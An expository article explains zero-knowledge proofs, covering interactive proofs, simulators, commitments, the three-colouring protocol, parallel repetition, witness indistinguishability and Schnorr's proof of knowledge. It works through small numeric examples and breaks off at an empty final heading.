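# Zero-knowledge proofs: convincing a verifier without revealing the secret

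## What it means to prove something and reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without the verifier learning anything else. Such proofs are useful when someone must prove a claim about a secret without revealing the secret. The idea comes from theoretical computer science in the early 1980s. In *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, a talk on the history of the subject, Goldwasser connects it with a puzzle about playing poker over the telephone. At the end of a game, the players released the secret numbers used to encode the cards so they could check that everyone had followed the rules. This raised the question of whether a player could prove they had played honestly while keeping the numbers secret.

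An ordinary proof usually reveals more than the truth of the claim. To prove that a large number is the product of two primes, for example, the prover can name the primes and let the verifier multiply them, but the verifier then knows the primes too. Information that makes a claim easy to check, like these primes, is called a witness. An NP statement is a claim that anyone can check quickly when given a witness. "Quickly", or "efficiently", means in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the statement. Finding a witness may take vastly longer than checking it, which is why a witness is worth keeping secret.

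### Interaction and chance

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) compared ordinary proofs to those written in a book, and proposed to study the kind a lecturer explains in class. A book's author has to answer every possible question in advance, whereas a lecturer only has to answer the questions the class asks. In their model, the verifier is an efficient program that may toss coins, question the prover and examine the answers. The prover may have unlimited computing power.

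Without the verifier's random coins, a prover could work out every question beforehand and send the whole exchange as one written proof, so the interaction would add nothing to an ordinary witness. The coins introduce a small chance of error, so an interactive proof has to meet two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement gets the verifier to accept. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with small probability, whatever the prover does. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) define "small" in the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*: for a statement of length $n$, the probability of error must fall below $1/n^k$ for every constant $k$ once $n$ is large enough. Repeating the protocol can make it far lower. The verifier has to trust its own coins, but it does not have to trust the prover or know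 what program the prover is running.

### An example with two graphs

The standard example comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. "These two graphs are isomorphic" is an NP statement, and the renaming is its witness.

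Call the graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$, and let $\varphi$ be a secret renaming that turns $G_0$ into $G_1$. One round of the protocol goes as follows.

1. The prover picks a random renaming $\pi$, applies it to $G_1$, and sends the resulting shuffled graph $H$.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and, depending on the result, asks for a renaming that turns $G_0$ into $H$ or for one that turns $G_1$ into $H$.
3. If the question was about $G_1$, the prover sends $\pi$. If it was about $G_0$, the prover sends the combined renaming "first $\varphi$, then $\pi$".
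4. The verifier applies the renaming and rejects unless the result is $H$.

A tiny case shows the mechanics. Let $G_0$ have the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and let $\varphi$ send 1, 2, 3, 4 to 3, 1, 4, 2. Then $G_1$ has the lines 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. The prover draws a $\pi$ that sends 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 3, 4, 1, which gives an $H$ with the lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4. Asked about $G_1$, the prover sends $\pi$. Asked about $G_0$, it sends the combination, which takes 1, 2, 3, 4 to 4, 2, 1, 3, and the verifier can confirm that this turns $G_0$ into $H$. (With four points anyone could find $\varphi$ by trial, of course.)

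An honest prover can always answer, so completeness holds without error. If the graphs are not isomorphic, $H$ cannot be isomorphic to both, so at least one of the two questions has no correct answer. The prover has to send $H$ before it hears the question, so the verifier catches it with probability at least 1/2 in each round. A cheating prover passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million.

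Each answer on its own is just a random renaming, so it reveals nothing about the secret $\varphi$. But a verifier who had both answers for the same $H$ could recover $\varphi$ by applying the combined renaming and then undoing $\pi$. The prover therefore answers only one question per shuffled graph and shuffles afresh for every round.

The protocol would be unnecessary if the verifier could always find the renaming alone. The verifier can do this for many pairs of graphs, but no known method is efficient for all of them. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) proves the best bound so far, $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps for graphs with $n$ points, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of $n$. The protocol's secrecy does not depend on the problem being hard. If someone found a fast algorithm, the conversation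 would still reveal nothing, but the verifier could find the renaming without the prover's help.

### What "nothing" means

Each answer looks random, which is a reason to expect secrecy but not a proof of it. A proof needs a definition of learning nothing. In 1985, Goldwasser and colleagues began with the notion of knowledge. On their account, a message conveys knowledge if it contains the result of a computation that the receiver could not have carried out. A hundred random bits contain a hundred bits of information but convey no knowledge, since the receiver could have produced such bits by tossing coins.

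"The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems" (1985) measures in bits how much knowledge a conversation conveys, with zero as the minimum. It gives the example of a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can produce the same conversations at a typewriter that the call would produce, there is no point in calling. If the invented conversations come out right only one time in four, the officer may reveal something, but no more than two bits.

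The formal definition uses a simulator, an efficient program that receives the statement but has no witness and never talks to the prover. A protocol is zero knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, there is a simulator that produces, for any true statement, conversations like the ones that verifier would have with the real prover. The comparison covers everything the verifier sees, including its own coin tosses.

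For the graph protocol, Goldreich and colleagues construct the simulator by reversing the order of events. The simulator first guesses the verifier's question by picking $G_0$ or $G_1$ with a coin toss, then shuffles that graph to make $H$ and gives $H$ to the verifier's program. If the program asks the question the simulator guessed, the simulator already has the answer and records the round. Otherwise, it discards the attempt, rewinds the program to the start of the round and tries again with fresh coins.

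Since $G_0$ and $G_1$ are isomorphic, randomly shuffling one is as likely to produce any particular $H$ as randomly shuffling the other. $H$ therefore gives no information about which question the simulator chose, so the verifier's question matches it with probability 1/2, whatever strategy the verifier uses. The simulator needs two attempts per round on average, or about 40 for a conversation of 20 rounds. The rounds it keeps occur with exactly the same probabilities as real ones.

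The simulator can produce a flawless conversation without the witness because it can rewind the verifier and discard failed attempts. A cheating prover cannot do the same because it gets only one attempt in a live exchange.

Suppose a verifier could use the conversation to compute part of $\varphi$. It could also run the simulator, apply the same computation to the simulated conversation, and get the same result without interacting with the prover. The verifier could therefore have computed efficiently before the conversation anything it can compute efficiently afterwards, given only that the statement is true. Goldwasser compares this to a dinner where everything your companion says is so predictable that you might as well have stayed home.

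A transcript is worthless as evidence to a third party for much the same reason. The verifier is convinced because it knows that it received $H$ before tossing its coin. Someone who reads the record later cannot tell whether the graph or the question came first, and anybody can write a perfect record by choosing the question first, even for two graphs that are not isomorphic. In Goldwasser's example, a computer that checks a user's password by a zero-knowledge proof "doesn't learn how to convince someone else."

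The definition has to cover verifiers that break the rules. In the 1989 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues give an example of a protocol that leaks information to such a verifier. The prover claims that a number $y$ is not a square modulo $x$, meaning that no whole number's square leaves remainder $y$ when divided by $x$. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose between sending a random square and sending a random square multiplied by $y$, both modulo $x$, and asks which it sent. A powerful prover can always tell if $y$ is not a square, but can only guess if $y$ is a square, because the two cases then look alike. An honest verifier learns nothing from the reply, since it tossed the coin itself. But a dishonest verifier can send 42 instead and find out whether 42 is a square modulo $x$. The three researchers knew of no efficient way to compute this.

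The definition also allows the verifier some extra information from the start, such as the record of an earlier conversation, and requires the simulation to work in spite of it. This addition made it possible to prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero knowledge when the parties repeat it.

### Degrees of secrecy and of soundness

Goldwasser and colleagues use an imagined judge to define how closely the simulated conversations must resemble the real ones. The judge receives samples that are either all real or all simulated and has to say which they are.

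In perfect zero knowledge, as in the graph protocol, the two distributions are identical, so the judge can do no better than guess, even with unlimited samples and time. Statistical zero knowledge allows a negligible difference. For example, a source of random 100-bit strings might never produce the string of all zeros and produce the string of all ones twice as often as it should. A judge with any realistic number of samples has practically no chance of noticing, however long they study them. In computational zero knowledge, the judge's time is limited as well, so the two distributions may be quite different as long as no efficient test can tell them apart. With good encryption, for example, no encryption of 0 is also an encryption of 1, so someone with enough time to break the code can always tell them apart, but they look the same to everyone else.

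Soundness also comes in a weaker form. In a proof in the strict sense, even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a small probability of getting a false statement accepted. In an argument, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, which makes cheating "infeasible (not impossible)", as Goldreich and colleagues put it. The distinction matters in practice because a prover can exploit the weakness of an argument only before the verifier decides, whereas someone exploiting the weakness of computational zero knowledge can keep the transcript and attack it decades later with better machines. When the secret has to last, it can make sense to accept an argument in return for perfect secrecy.

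### One-way functions and commitments

When security depends on limited computing power, some computation has to be hard, and cryptographers usually start from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given the output for a random input, no efficient program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate.

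Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some NP statements cannot be decided efficiently. If P equalled NP, an efficient program could find any witness, including an input that yields a given output. P ≠ NP was still open in late November 2026, when the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%. The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption, so it deserves at most that much confidence.

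One can use a one-way function to build a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The sender commits to a value by sending a message that hides it, and can later open the message only to that value. The two graphs give a toy version. To commit to a bit, the sender shuffles $G_0$ if the bit is 0 or $G_1$ if it is 1, and sends the result. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the bit and the shuffling.

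If the graphs are not isomorphic, the message matches only one of them, so the sender can never change the bit, but a receiver with enough computing power can discover it before the sender reveals it. If the graphs are isomorphic, the message contains no information about the bit, but the sender is bound only as long as they cannot find a renaming between the graphs. Every commitment made only by exchanging messages has this tradeoff, because hiding and binding cannot both hold against unlimited computing power. A commitment can also be made physically, for example with an opaque envelope. Given commitments of either kind, Goldreich and colleagues could extend zero-knowledge proofs from a few special problems to every NP statement.

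## Interactive zero-knowledge proofs for every NP statement

The protocol for isomorphic graphs relies on the fact that no one can tell which of the two graphs a shuffled copy came from. Most NP statements have no similar property, but Goldreich and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof. They needed a protocol for only one problem, colouring a graph with three colours, because an efficient program can rewrite any NP statement as a statement about such a colouring.

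### The three-colouring protocol

A graph is three-colourable if one can give each point one of three colours so that every line joins two points of different colours. The colouring is the witness. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) explains why this problem suits zero-knowledge proofs. A colouring is correct exactly when it is correct on every line, but if the prover first randomly swaps the colours, the two colours on any single line reveal nothing.

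For a graph with $m$ lines, one round goes as follows.

1. The prover picks one of the six ways to rename the three colours at random, and recolours the graph accordingly.
2. The prover commits to the new colour of each point separately and sends all the commitments.
3. The verifier picks one of the $m$ lines at random.
4. The prover opens the commitments for the two ends of that line and no others.
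5. The verifier rejects unless the openings are valid and show two different colours.

The prover can use locked boxes and hand over two keys in step 4. In the digital version, the prover commits to a colour $c$ by drawing a random string $r$ and sending $f(c, r)$, where $f$ is an encryption function that never gives the same output for two different colours. To open the commitment, the prover reveals $c$ and $r$, and the verifier recomputes $f(c, r)$.

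An honest prover always passes. If the graph is not three-colourable, at least one line is wrong whatever the prover commits to, and the verifier picks such a line with probability at least $1/m$. This is much smaller than the 1/2 of the isomorphism protocol, so the verifier needs many more rounds. A cheating prover passes $k$ rounds with probability at most $(1 - 1/m)^k$. With 100 lines, it can pass a single round up to 99% of the time, but 2,000 rounds with a probability of at most about 2 in a billion. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe $m^2$ rounds, which makes the probability less than $e^{-m}$.

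The prover has to rename the colours afresh every round. Otherwise the verifier could ask about one line after another and piece the colouring together. With the renaming, the verifier sees each of the six ordered pairs of different colours with probability 1/6, independently of other rounds. The prover also has to refuse questions about two points that no line joins. Those points may or may not share a colour, so an honest answer would tell the verifier something it could not have predicted.

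### The simulator

The simulator has no colouring, so it prepares to open only one line, which it picks at random. It commits to two different random colours at that line's ends and to a dummy value, 0, everywhere else, then gives the commitments to the verifier's program. If the program selects the prepared line, the simulator opens the two commitments and records the round. If not, it rewinds the program and tries again with a new random line and new commitments. This takes about $m$ attempts per round, or about 200,000 attempts for 2,000 rounds on a graph with 100 lines.

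The proof that this simulation works uses the commitments' hiding property twice. First, a cheating verifier may choose its line by studying the commitments. If it could detect the dummy values, it could always ask about a line the simulator could not answer, and the simulator would never finish. Because the commitments hide their contents, the verifier's choice is practically independent of the line the simulator prepared, so the simulator's guess is right with probability close to $1/m$.

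Second, the record contains all the unopened commitments. In a real conversation they hold a correct colouring, and in a simulated one they hold zeros. One can turn the real record into the simulated one by replacing one commitment at a time, round by round. If an efficient test could tell the two records apart, its behaviour would have to change noticeably at some step. At that step the test would be distinguishing a commitment to a colour from a commitment to 0, which contradicts the hiding property.

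The test in this argument may have a particular graph and its colouring built in. Goldreich and colleagues therefore assume commitments whose contents stay hidden even from attackers given extra advice for each input length. They did not know whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

The result is computational zero knowledge, because someone with unlimited time could open every commitment and find zeros in a simulated record or the colouring in a real one. Commitments that hide their contents even from unlimited computing power give a statistical zero-knowledge argument instead. Vadhan recounts that both kinds of commitment can be built from any one-way function.

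### From three-colouring to Sudoku

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so an efficient program can translate any NP statement into a graph that is three-colourable exactly when the statement is true. A zero-knowledge protocol for three-colouring can therefore be used to prove any true NP statement.

Take the claim that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. The first step is to turn the puzzle into 729 yes-or-no questions of the form "does this cell hold this digit?" and the rules into clauses, lists of options of which at least one must hold. Each of the 81 cells must hold at least one of the nine digits. There are 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and for each pair and each digit, at least one of the two cells must lack that digit. That makes 7,371 clauses. (No separate rule against two digits in one cell is necessary, because a row has only nine digits to go round its nine cells.)

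The second step builds the graph. Three points joined in a triangle must have three different colours, which serve as "true", "false" and "neutral". Each question becomes a "yes" point and a "no" point, joined to each other and to the neutral point, so one of them is true and the other false. A clause with two options gets two new points, which are joined to each other and to the true point. Each new point is also joined to the point for one of the options. If both options are false, both new points must be neutral, which is impossible because they are joined. If at least one option is true, the new points can be coloured correctly. Chains of similar pieces handle the clauses with nine options, and each digit printed in the puzzle is fixed by a single line from its "yes" point to the false point.

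For a puzzle with 30 printed digits, this construction gives a graph of about 18,000 points and 42,000 lines. Reducing the chance of successful cheating to 2 in a billion takes about 840,000 rounds and 15 billion commitments. This is efficient in the theoretical sense but impractical for a newspaper puzzle.

A protocol designed for Sudoku is far more efficient. The prover renames the nine digits at random and commits to the 81 cells. The verifier then asks to see one row, column or box, or all the cells with printed digits, which makes 28 possible questions. About 550 rounds and 45,000 commitments give the same assurance. The general theorem establishes what is possible, but anyone who wants a practical proof looks for a better protocol. Goldreich and colleagues pointed to more efficient ones that avoid colouring and work with the circuit that checks the witness.

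The prover needs only ordinary computing power, because the standard translations also convert witnesses, so someone who has solved the Sudoku can quickly compute the colouring. This makes the theorem useful in cryptography. "The message I just sent is the one the rules prescribe, given the secret I committed to earlier" is an NP statement, with the secret as its witness. The poker players can therefore prove after every move that they are playing honestly, without revealing their numbers. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson turned this into a general method for converting protocols that work among honest participants into protocols that withstand cheating.

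### Repetition in sequence

All of this depends on being able to repeat a protocol safely. Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, explain that the original 1985 definition does not guarantee that a zero-knowledge protocol remains zero-knowledge when repeated. That definition covers only verifiers that start with nothing but the statement. In the second run, a verifier also has information from the first, and in a larger protocol it may have information from elsewhere.

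The later, stricter definition, which allows for such outside information, makes sequential repetition safe. After each round, everything in the verifier's memory counts as outside information for the next. The simulator for the whole conversation therefore simulates the rounds in order, passing the resulting memory from each to the next. To check the result, Goldreich and Oren replace real rounds with simulated ones, one at a time. If a test could tell the fully real conversation from the fully simulated one, it could also tell apart two versions that differ only in whether one round is real or simulated, and the simulator for that round would be faulty.

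The colouring protocol meets the stronger requirement unchanged. Its simulator is black-box, meaning that it runs and rewinds the verifier's program without inspecting its contents, so it works whatever extra information the program contains. Goldreich and Oren prove that every protocol with a black-box simulator meets this requirement.

### Repetition in parallel

Running 2,000 rounds in sequence takes thousands of messages, each of which has to wait for the one before. Running all the rounds at once would be much faster and take only three messages. The prover would send 2,000 sets of commitments, the verifier would reply with 2,000 lines, one for each set, and the prover would open the commitments for those lines.

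Parallel repetition preserves soundness in a strict proof because the commitments fix the colours before the verifier picks its lines, so the bound $(1 - 1/m)^k$ still holds. For arguments, however, *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025) reports that parallel repetition does not always make cheating harder, although Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor proved that it does for every three-message argument.

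Running the rounds in parallel makes secrecy harder to guarantee only against a verifier that cheats. An honest verifier picks its lines without looking at the commitments, so a simulator can pick them first and prepare for every one. *The Knowledge Complexity of Quantum Problems* (2025) relies on the fact that zero knowledge against honest verifiers survives parallel repetition. A cheating verifier can make all 2,000 of its picks depend on all the commitments together. The simulator then has to guess every line at once, with a chance of 1 in $100^{2000}$, and it cannot fix wrong guesses one at a time, since changing any commitment may change every line the verifier picks. When the rounds run in sequence, the simulator can keep each correct guess before making the next.

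The failure of one simulator does not prove that the protocol leaks. But in *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols* (1990), Feige and Shamir gave an example of a zero-knowledge protocol that reveals the whole secret when two copies run at once. The secret is a discrete logarithm, the number $w$ for which $g^w$ leaves remainder $x$ when divided by a prime $p$. The verifier first tries to guess $w$ and reports whether it succeeded. If it reports failure, as it almost always does, the prover gives an ordinary zero-knowledge proof that it knows $w$. If it reports success, the verifier must prove in zero knowledge that it knows $w$, and the prover then sends $w$ openly. A single run is zero knowledge because the prover sends $w$ only to a verifier that already has it. But a verifier facing two copies can report failure to the first and success to the second, then pass the first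 copy's proof on to the second as its own, and the second copy will send it $w$.

Feige and Shamir designed that protocol to fail, but whether the parallel colouring protocol also fails remained open for more than 30 years. Goldreich and Krawczyk showed early on that it has no black-box simulator unless NP problems are easy. In *Goldreich-Krawczyk Revisited* (2025), Rotem extends this limit to parallel repetitions of every proof in which the verifier sends only random coins. These results did not rule out simulators that read the verifier's code.

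Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum (2021), in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes*, ruled these out as well, assuming that systems of linear equations with small random errors are hard to solve. They consider a verifier that computes its choice of lines from the commitments with a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles its input. With the right hash function, no efficient program can make up an accepting conversation about a graph that is not three-colourable. A record of an accepting conversation would therefore convince a third party that the graph is three-colourable. A simulator would have to produce such records for every three-colourable graph without a colouring, and would fail for all other graphs. Running it would therefore efficiently decide three-colouring, and hence every NP problem.

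This verifier gains a proof it can show to others, which is more than "nothing" but may be far less than the colouring. The result applies to one natural commitment scheme, in which the prover encrypts each colour with a public key. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether a specially designed scheme would preserve zero knowledge.

One way to save rounds without giving up zero knowledge is to make the verifier commit to all its lines before it sees any colours. The simulator can then send dummy commitments, wait for the verifier to reveal its lines, rewind to just after the verifier committed, and prepare the right colours for those lines. Goldreich and Kahan used this approach to build a five-message proof, under a stronger assumption than one-way functions.

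### Hiding which witness the prover used

Feige and Shamir also proposed a weaker kind of secrecy that does survive parallel repetition. A protocol is witness indistinguishable if the verifier cannot tell which of several witnesses the prover is using, even if the verifier knows all of them. Every zero-knowledge protocol has this property, because a simulator with no witness can produce conversations that look like the real ones, whichever witness the prover uses.

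Witness indistinguishability is preserved better than zero knowledge when many runs are combined, because its definition involves no simulator. Suppose that many provers run at once and all switch from one set of witnesses to another. If the verifier noticed, it would also notice when some single prover switched while the rest did not. But the verifier could have imitated the rest itself, given their witnesses as outside information, so it would be telling two witnesses apart in a single run, which the definition rules out. The same argument covers protocols that run in parallel, in sequence or with their messages interleaved in any order. Two thousand parallel rounds of three-colouring are therefore witness indistinguishable, even where they are not zero knowledge.

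Witness indistinguishability protects nothing when a statement has only one witness. A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, so a prover could reveal it and still satisfy the definition. Feige and Shamir address this by giving the statement a second witness. To prove her identity, a user publishes two outputs of a one-way function, keeps the input for only one of them, and proves that she knows an input for at least one.

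Suppose a cheating verifier could work out one of the inputs from these conversations. Somebody could then use it to invert the function at a new output $y$ by creating a second output with a known input, publishing the two in random order, and playing the prover with the known input. The verifier cannot tell which input the prover is using, so about half of its successes would produce an input for $y$, contradicting the assumption that the function is one-way. The protocol is therefore witness hiding, meaning that the verifier may learn something but not enough to produce a full witness. This is enough for proving one's identity, since an impostor needs the whole secret.

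Witness hiding can also help build a full zero-knowledge protocol. In another construction by Feige and Shamir, the verifier supplies a commitment scheme with a trapdoor, a secret that allows its holder to open a commitment to any value. The verifier then proves in a witness-hiding way that it knows the trapdoor. The prover cannot learn the trapdoor, so it cannot change the values it has committed to. The simulator can get the trapdoor by rewinding the verifier, and can then open every commitment to any value. This gives five-message zero-knowledge arguments for every NP statement from one-way functions alone.

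### Beyond NP

An interactive proof can also establish statements that have no known short witness. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues extended the theorem to all such statements in *Everything provable is provable in zero-knowledge*, showing that, given secure encryption, any statement with an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge one. The prover follows the original proof but commits to its answers instead of revealing them. The verifier can still ask its questions without seeing the answers, because every interactive proof has a version in which the questions are random coin flips. At the end, the prover shows in zero knowledge that the hidden answers would have made the verifier accept. This claim is an NP statement whose witness is the answers and the openings of the commitments, so the colouring protocol can prove it. The theorem can't be extended further, because a zero-knowledge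 proof is itself an interactive proof.

Soon afterwards, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, showed how much this covers by proving that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. One example is the claim that the first player can force a win in a board game that is played on an $n \times n$ board and ends within $n^2$ moves. A full strategy needs a reply to every line of play, so it is far too long to write down, and nobody knows a short witness that could replace it. Yet a sufficiently powerful prover could convince an ordinary computer that the first player can force a win, without revealing any good moves.

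*Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Finite Field Arithmetic* describes a zero-knowledge version of Shamir's protocol with the same number of rounds and the same amount of communication, up to constant factors. This version relies on more specific assumptions than the existence of one-way functions, such as the security of the RSA cryptosystem. The main obstacle is that the prover may need an astronomical amount of time to compute its answers. For NP statements, a prover with a witness can compute them efficiently, so cryptographers usually stay within NP and give the prover a witness.

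## Proving that one knows a secret

Proving that a witness exists is sometimes worthless because everyone already knows that one does. For example, every whole number has a complete factorisation, but finding the factors of a very large number may be infeasible. Someone who has the factors will want to prove that they know them, and whether this claim is true depends on the prover as well as the number. Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987) gave the first formal definition of such a proof of knowledge in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*.

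Discrete logarithms are another example. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. The discrete logarithm of 13 is 7, the exponent that produces it. To confirm that 13 has a discrete logarithm, a verifier only has to check that $13^{11}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23, because only these 11 numbers pass that test. In a group of $2^{140}$ numbers the check is still easy, but no known method for ordinary computers finds the exponent in a realistic time.

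A proof of knowledge can also reveal less than an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, which reveals one bit, namely that the statement is true. Feige and colleagues showed that if "yes" and "no" answers to a question both have short witnesses, a prover can show that it knows the answer without revealing which it is. In their informal example, a mathematician convinces a sceptic that he has settled Fermat's last theorem, then still open, without revealing whether he has a proof or a counterexample.

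### Schnorr's protocol

In *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards*, Schnorr (1991) adapted a protocol by Chaum, Evertse and van de Graaf into an efficient way to prove knowledge of a discrete logarithm. Everyone knows two primes $p$ and $q$, a number $g$ whose powers modulo $p$ repeat after $q$ steps, and the prover's number $h = g^x \bmod p$. Only the prover knows $x$. In a small example, $p = 23$, $g = 2$, $q = 11$, $x = 7$ and $h = 13$.

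1. The prover picks a random $r$ below $q$ and sends $a = g^r \bmod p$. With $r = 3$, it sends 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge $e$ of $t$ bits, where $2^t$ is less than $q$. Here $t = 3$, so the challenge is between 0 and 7. Say it is 4.
3. The prover sends $z = r + ex \bmod q$. Here $3 + 4 \times 7 = 31$, which leaves remainder 9 when divided by 11.
4. The verifier accepts if $g^z$ and $a h^e$ leave the same remainder modulo $p$. Here $2^9 = 512$ and $8 \times 13^4 = 228{,}488$, and both leave remainder 6.

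An honest prover always passes, because $g^{r+ex} = g^r (g^x)^e$. The random $r$ masks $x$ in the response, as long as nobody can work out $r$ from $a$.

A prover who doesn't know $x$ can guess the challenge, pick any $z$, and calculate an $a$ that will pass the check if the guess is right. This succeeds with probability $1/2^t$, or 1 in 8 in the example. Schnorr proposed 72-bit challenges for signatures, which reduce the probability to about 1 in $5 \times 10^{21}$.

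### Getting the secret out

It is hard to define what it means for a program to know the number 7. The number might appear only briefly in the program's memory, or be spread through its code in an unrecognisable form. Feige and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a prover as knowing a secret if an efficient program, now called a knowledge extractor, can compute the secret by running the prover. The extractor doesn't need to read the prover's code, but it may rewind the prover and ask a different question.

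In the example, the extractor records the first message 8, sends the challenge 4 and gets the response 9. It then rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent 8 and sends the challenge 1. The prover still has $r = 3$, so it responds with $3 + 7 = 10$. This also passes the check, since $2^{10}$ and $8 \times 13$ both leave remainder 12. The two responses differ only because $x$ was multiplied by 4 in one and by 1 in the other, so

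$$x = \frac{9 - 10}{4 - 1} = \frac{-1}{3} = 7 \pmod{11}.$$

(Dividing by 3 modulo 11 means multiplying by 4, because $3 \times 4 = 12$ leaves remainder 1. And $-4$ is the same as 7 modulo 11.)

The same subtraction works for any two different challenges. Damgård (2010), in *On Σ-protocols*, calls this property special soundness. It means that anyone can efficiently compute a witness from two accepting conversations with the same first message and different challenges. The graph isomorphism protocol also has this property, since anyone with both answers about one shuffled graph can compute the secret renaming.

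A real prover may fail most of the time, and then the extractor has to search for two successes. Damgård pictures a table with a row for each set of random choices the prover could make and a column for each challenge, with a 1 wherever the verifier would accept. The extractor needs two 1s in the same row. If the prover passes 1% of the time, the extractor finds its first 1 after about 100 random tries. More than half of all the 1s are in rows that are at least 0.5% full, because the emptier rows cannot hold more than half of them. The first 1 is therefore more likely than not to be in one of these fuller rows, where the extractor needs about 200 more tries to find a second. If the search takes too long, the extractor gives up on that row and starts again.

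The method fails against a prover that guesses the challenge, because each row then contains a single 1. Such a prover passes with probability $1/2^t$, and Damgård shows that the extractor works against every prover that passes with a higher probability. This threshold is the knowledge error, the probability that a prover can convince the verifier without knowing a witness. One round of the graph isomorphism protocol has a knowledge error of 1/2.

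### What was wrong with the first definitions

Feige and colleagues required extraction only from provers that succeed with non-negligible probability, meaning at least $1/n^c$ for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the length of the statement. Ignoring the other provers seemed safe because cryptographers routinely ignore negligible probabilities, but some of those provers succeed with probabilities that are not negligible. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every $c$, and Bellare and Goldreich (1992) pointed out in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* that "negligible is not the negation of non-negligible", so a probability can be neither.

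Their counterexample is a prover that claims to know solutions to logical formulas and succeeds with probability $1/n^k$, where $k$ is the size of the formula's longest clause. Suppose that for every $k$ there are formulas with arbitrarily large $n$. The probability is then neither negligible, because it equals $1/n^3$ for infinitely many formulas, nor non-negligible, because for any $c$ it is smaller than $1/n^c$ for infinitely many others. The old definition did not guarantee a single extractor that works for all of these formulas.

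This gap is a problem when one party sends a secret only to someone who has proved that they already know it, as in Feige and Shamir's example of a protocol that fails in parallel. To show that the sender gives nothing away, a simulator has to produce the secret, which it gets by running the extractor on the recipient. Without an extractor, the argument fails in cases too common to ignore. Bellare and Goldreich found this flaw in the security argument for an encryption scheme whose decryption module answers only people who prove that they already know the message. They thought the scheme was secure, but nobody had proved it.

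In their own definition, the extractor must succeed against every prover whose success probability $\varepsilon$ exceeds the knowledge error $\kappa$, however slightly, but it may take longer against worse provers. Its average number of steps must be at most

$$\frac{n^c}{\varepsilon - \kappa}$$

for some constant $c$, counting each call to the prover as one step. Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, later offered a version with a strict time limit instead of an average.

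Bellare and Goldreich also disagreed with Feige and colleagues' decision to exclude provers with unlimited computing power from the definition. Feige and colleagues had reasoned that such provers know everything about their inputs anyway. But the extractor has to be efficient apart from its calls to the prover, so whatever it finds with the prover's help is still evidence about that prover.

### Writing the conversation without the secret

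The simulator for Schnorr's protocol uses the guesser's trick. It picks the challenge and the response first, say $e = 2$ and $z = 5$, and then computes a first message that fits. Modulo 23, $2^5$ is 9 and $13^2$ is 8, so the first message must be 4, because $4 \times 8 = 32$ is also 9 modulo 23. The conversation "4, 2, 5" passes the check, and conversations made this way occur with exactly the same probabilities as real ones between an honest prover and an honest verifier.

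So an efficient program can extract the secret from the prover, yet the verifier gets nothing from the conversation that it could not have produced itself. Both are possible because the extractor can rewind the prover and a real verifier cannot. A real verifier gets one response for each first message, and the prover uses a new $r$ in the next conversation. If the prover ever used the same $r$ for two different challenges, anyone who recorded both conversations could compute $x$ by the subtraction above. Rewinding has two opposite uses, as Feige and colleagues observed. The extractor rewinds the prover to collect more responses, and the simulator rewinds the verifier to avoid challenges it cannot answer.

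Against a dishonest verifier, the simulator has to guess the whole challenge in advance, as in parallel three-colouring. This takes about eight attempts with 3-bit challenges but is infeasible with 72-bit challenges. Damgård notes that the protocol is therefore not known to be zero knowledge.

One remedy is to have the honest prover run the simulator herself. Suppose a user publishes two numbers, 13 and 3, and wants to prove that she knows the discrete logarithm of at least one. She knows the logarithm of 13. For 3, she invents a conversation by choosing challenge 2 and response 6, then computing the first message that fits them, which is 2. She sends the first messages, 8 for 13 and 2 for 3, and the verifier replies with a single challenge, 6. Her challenges for the two numbers must differ in exactly the binary digits where 6 has a 1. Since 6 is 110 and her challenge for 3 is 010, her challenge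 for 13 must be 100, or 4, which she can answer with 9 as before.

The prover can choose one of the challenges freely but not both, so she must know at least one of the secrets. The verifier sees two valid conversations and, even by cheating, cannot tell which one she invented. This applies Feige and Shamir's two-witness idea to Schnorr's protocol, and it makes the protocol witness hiding if discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

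### Provers that an attacker can reset

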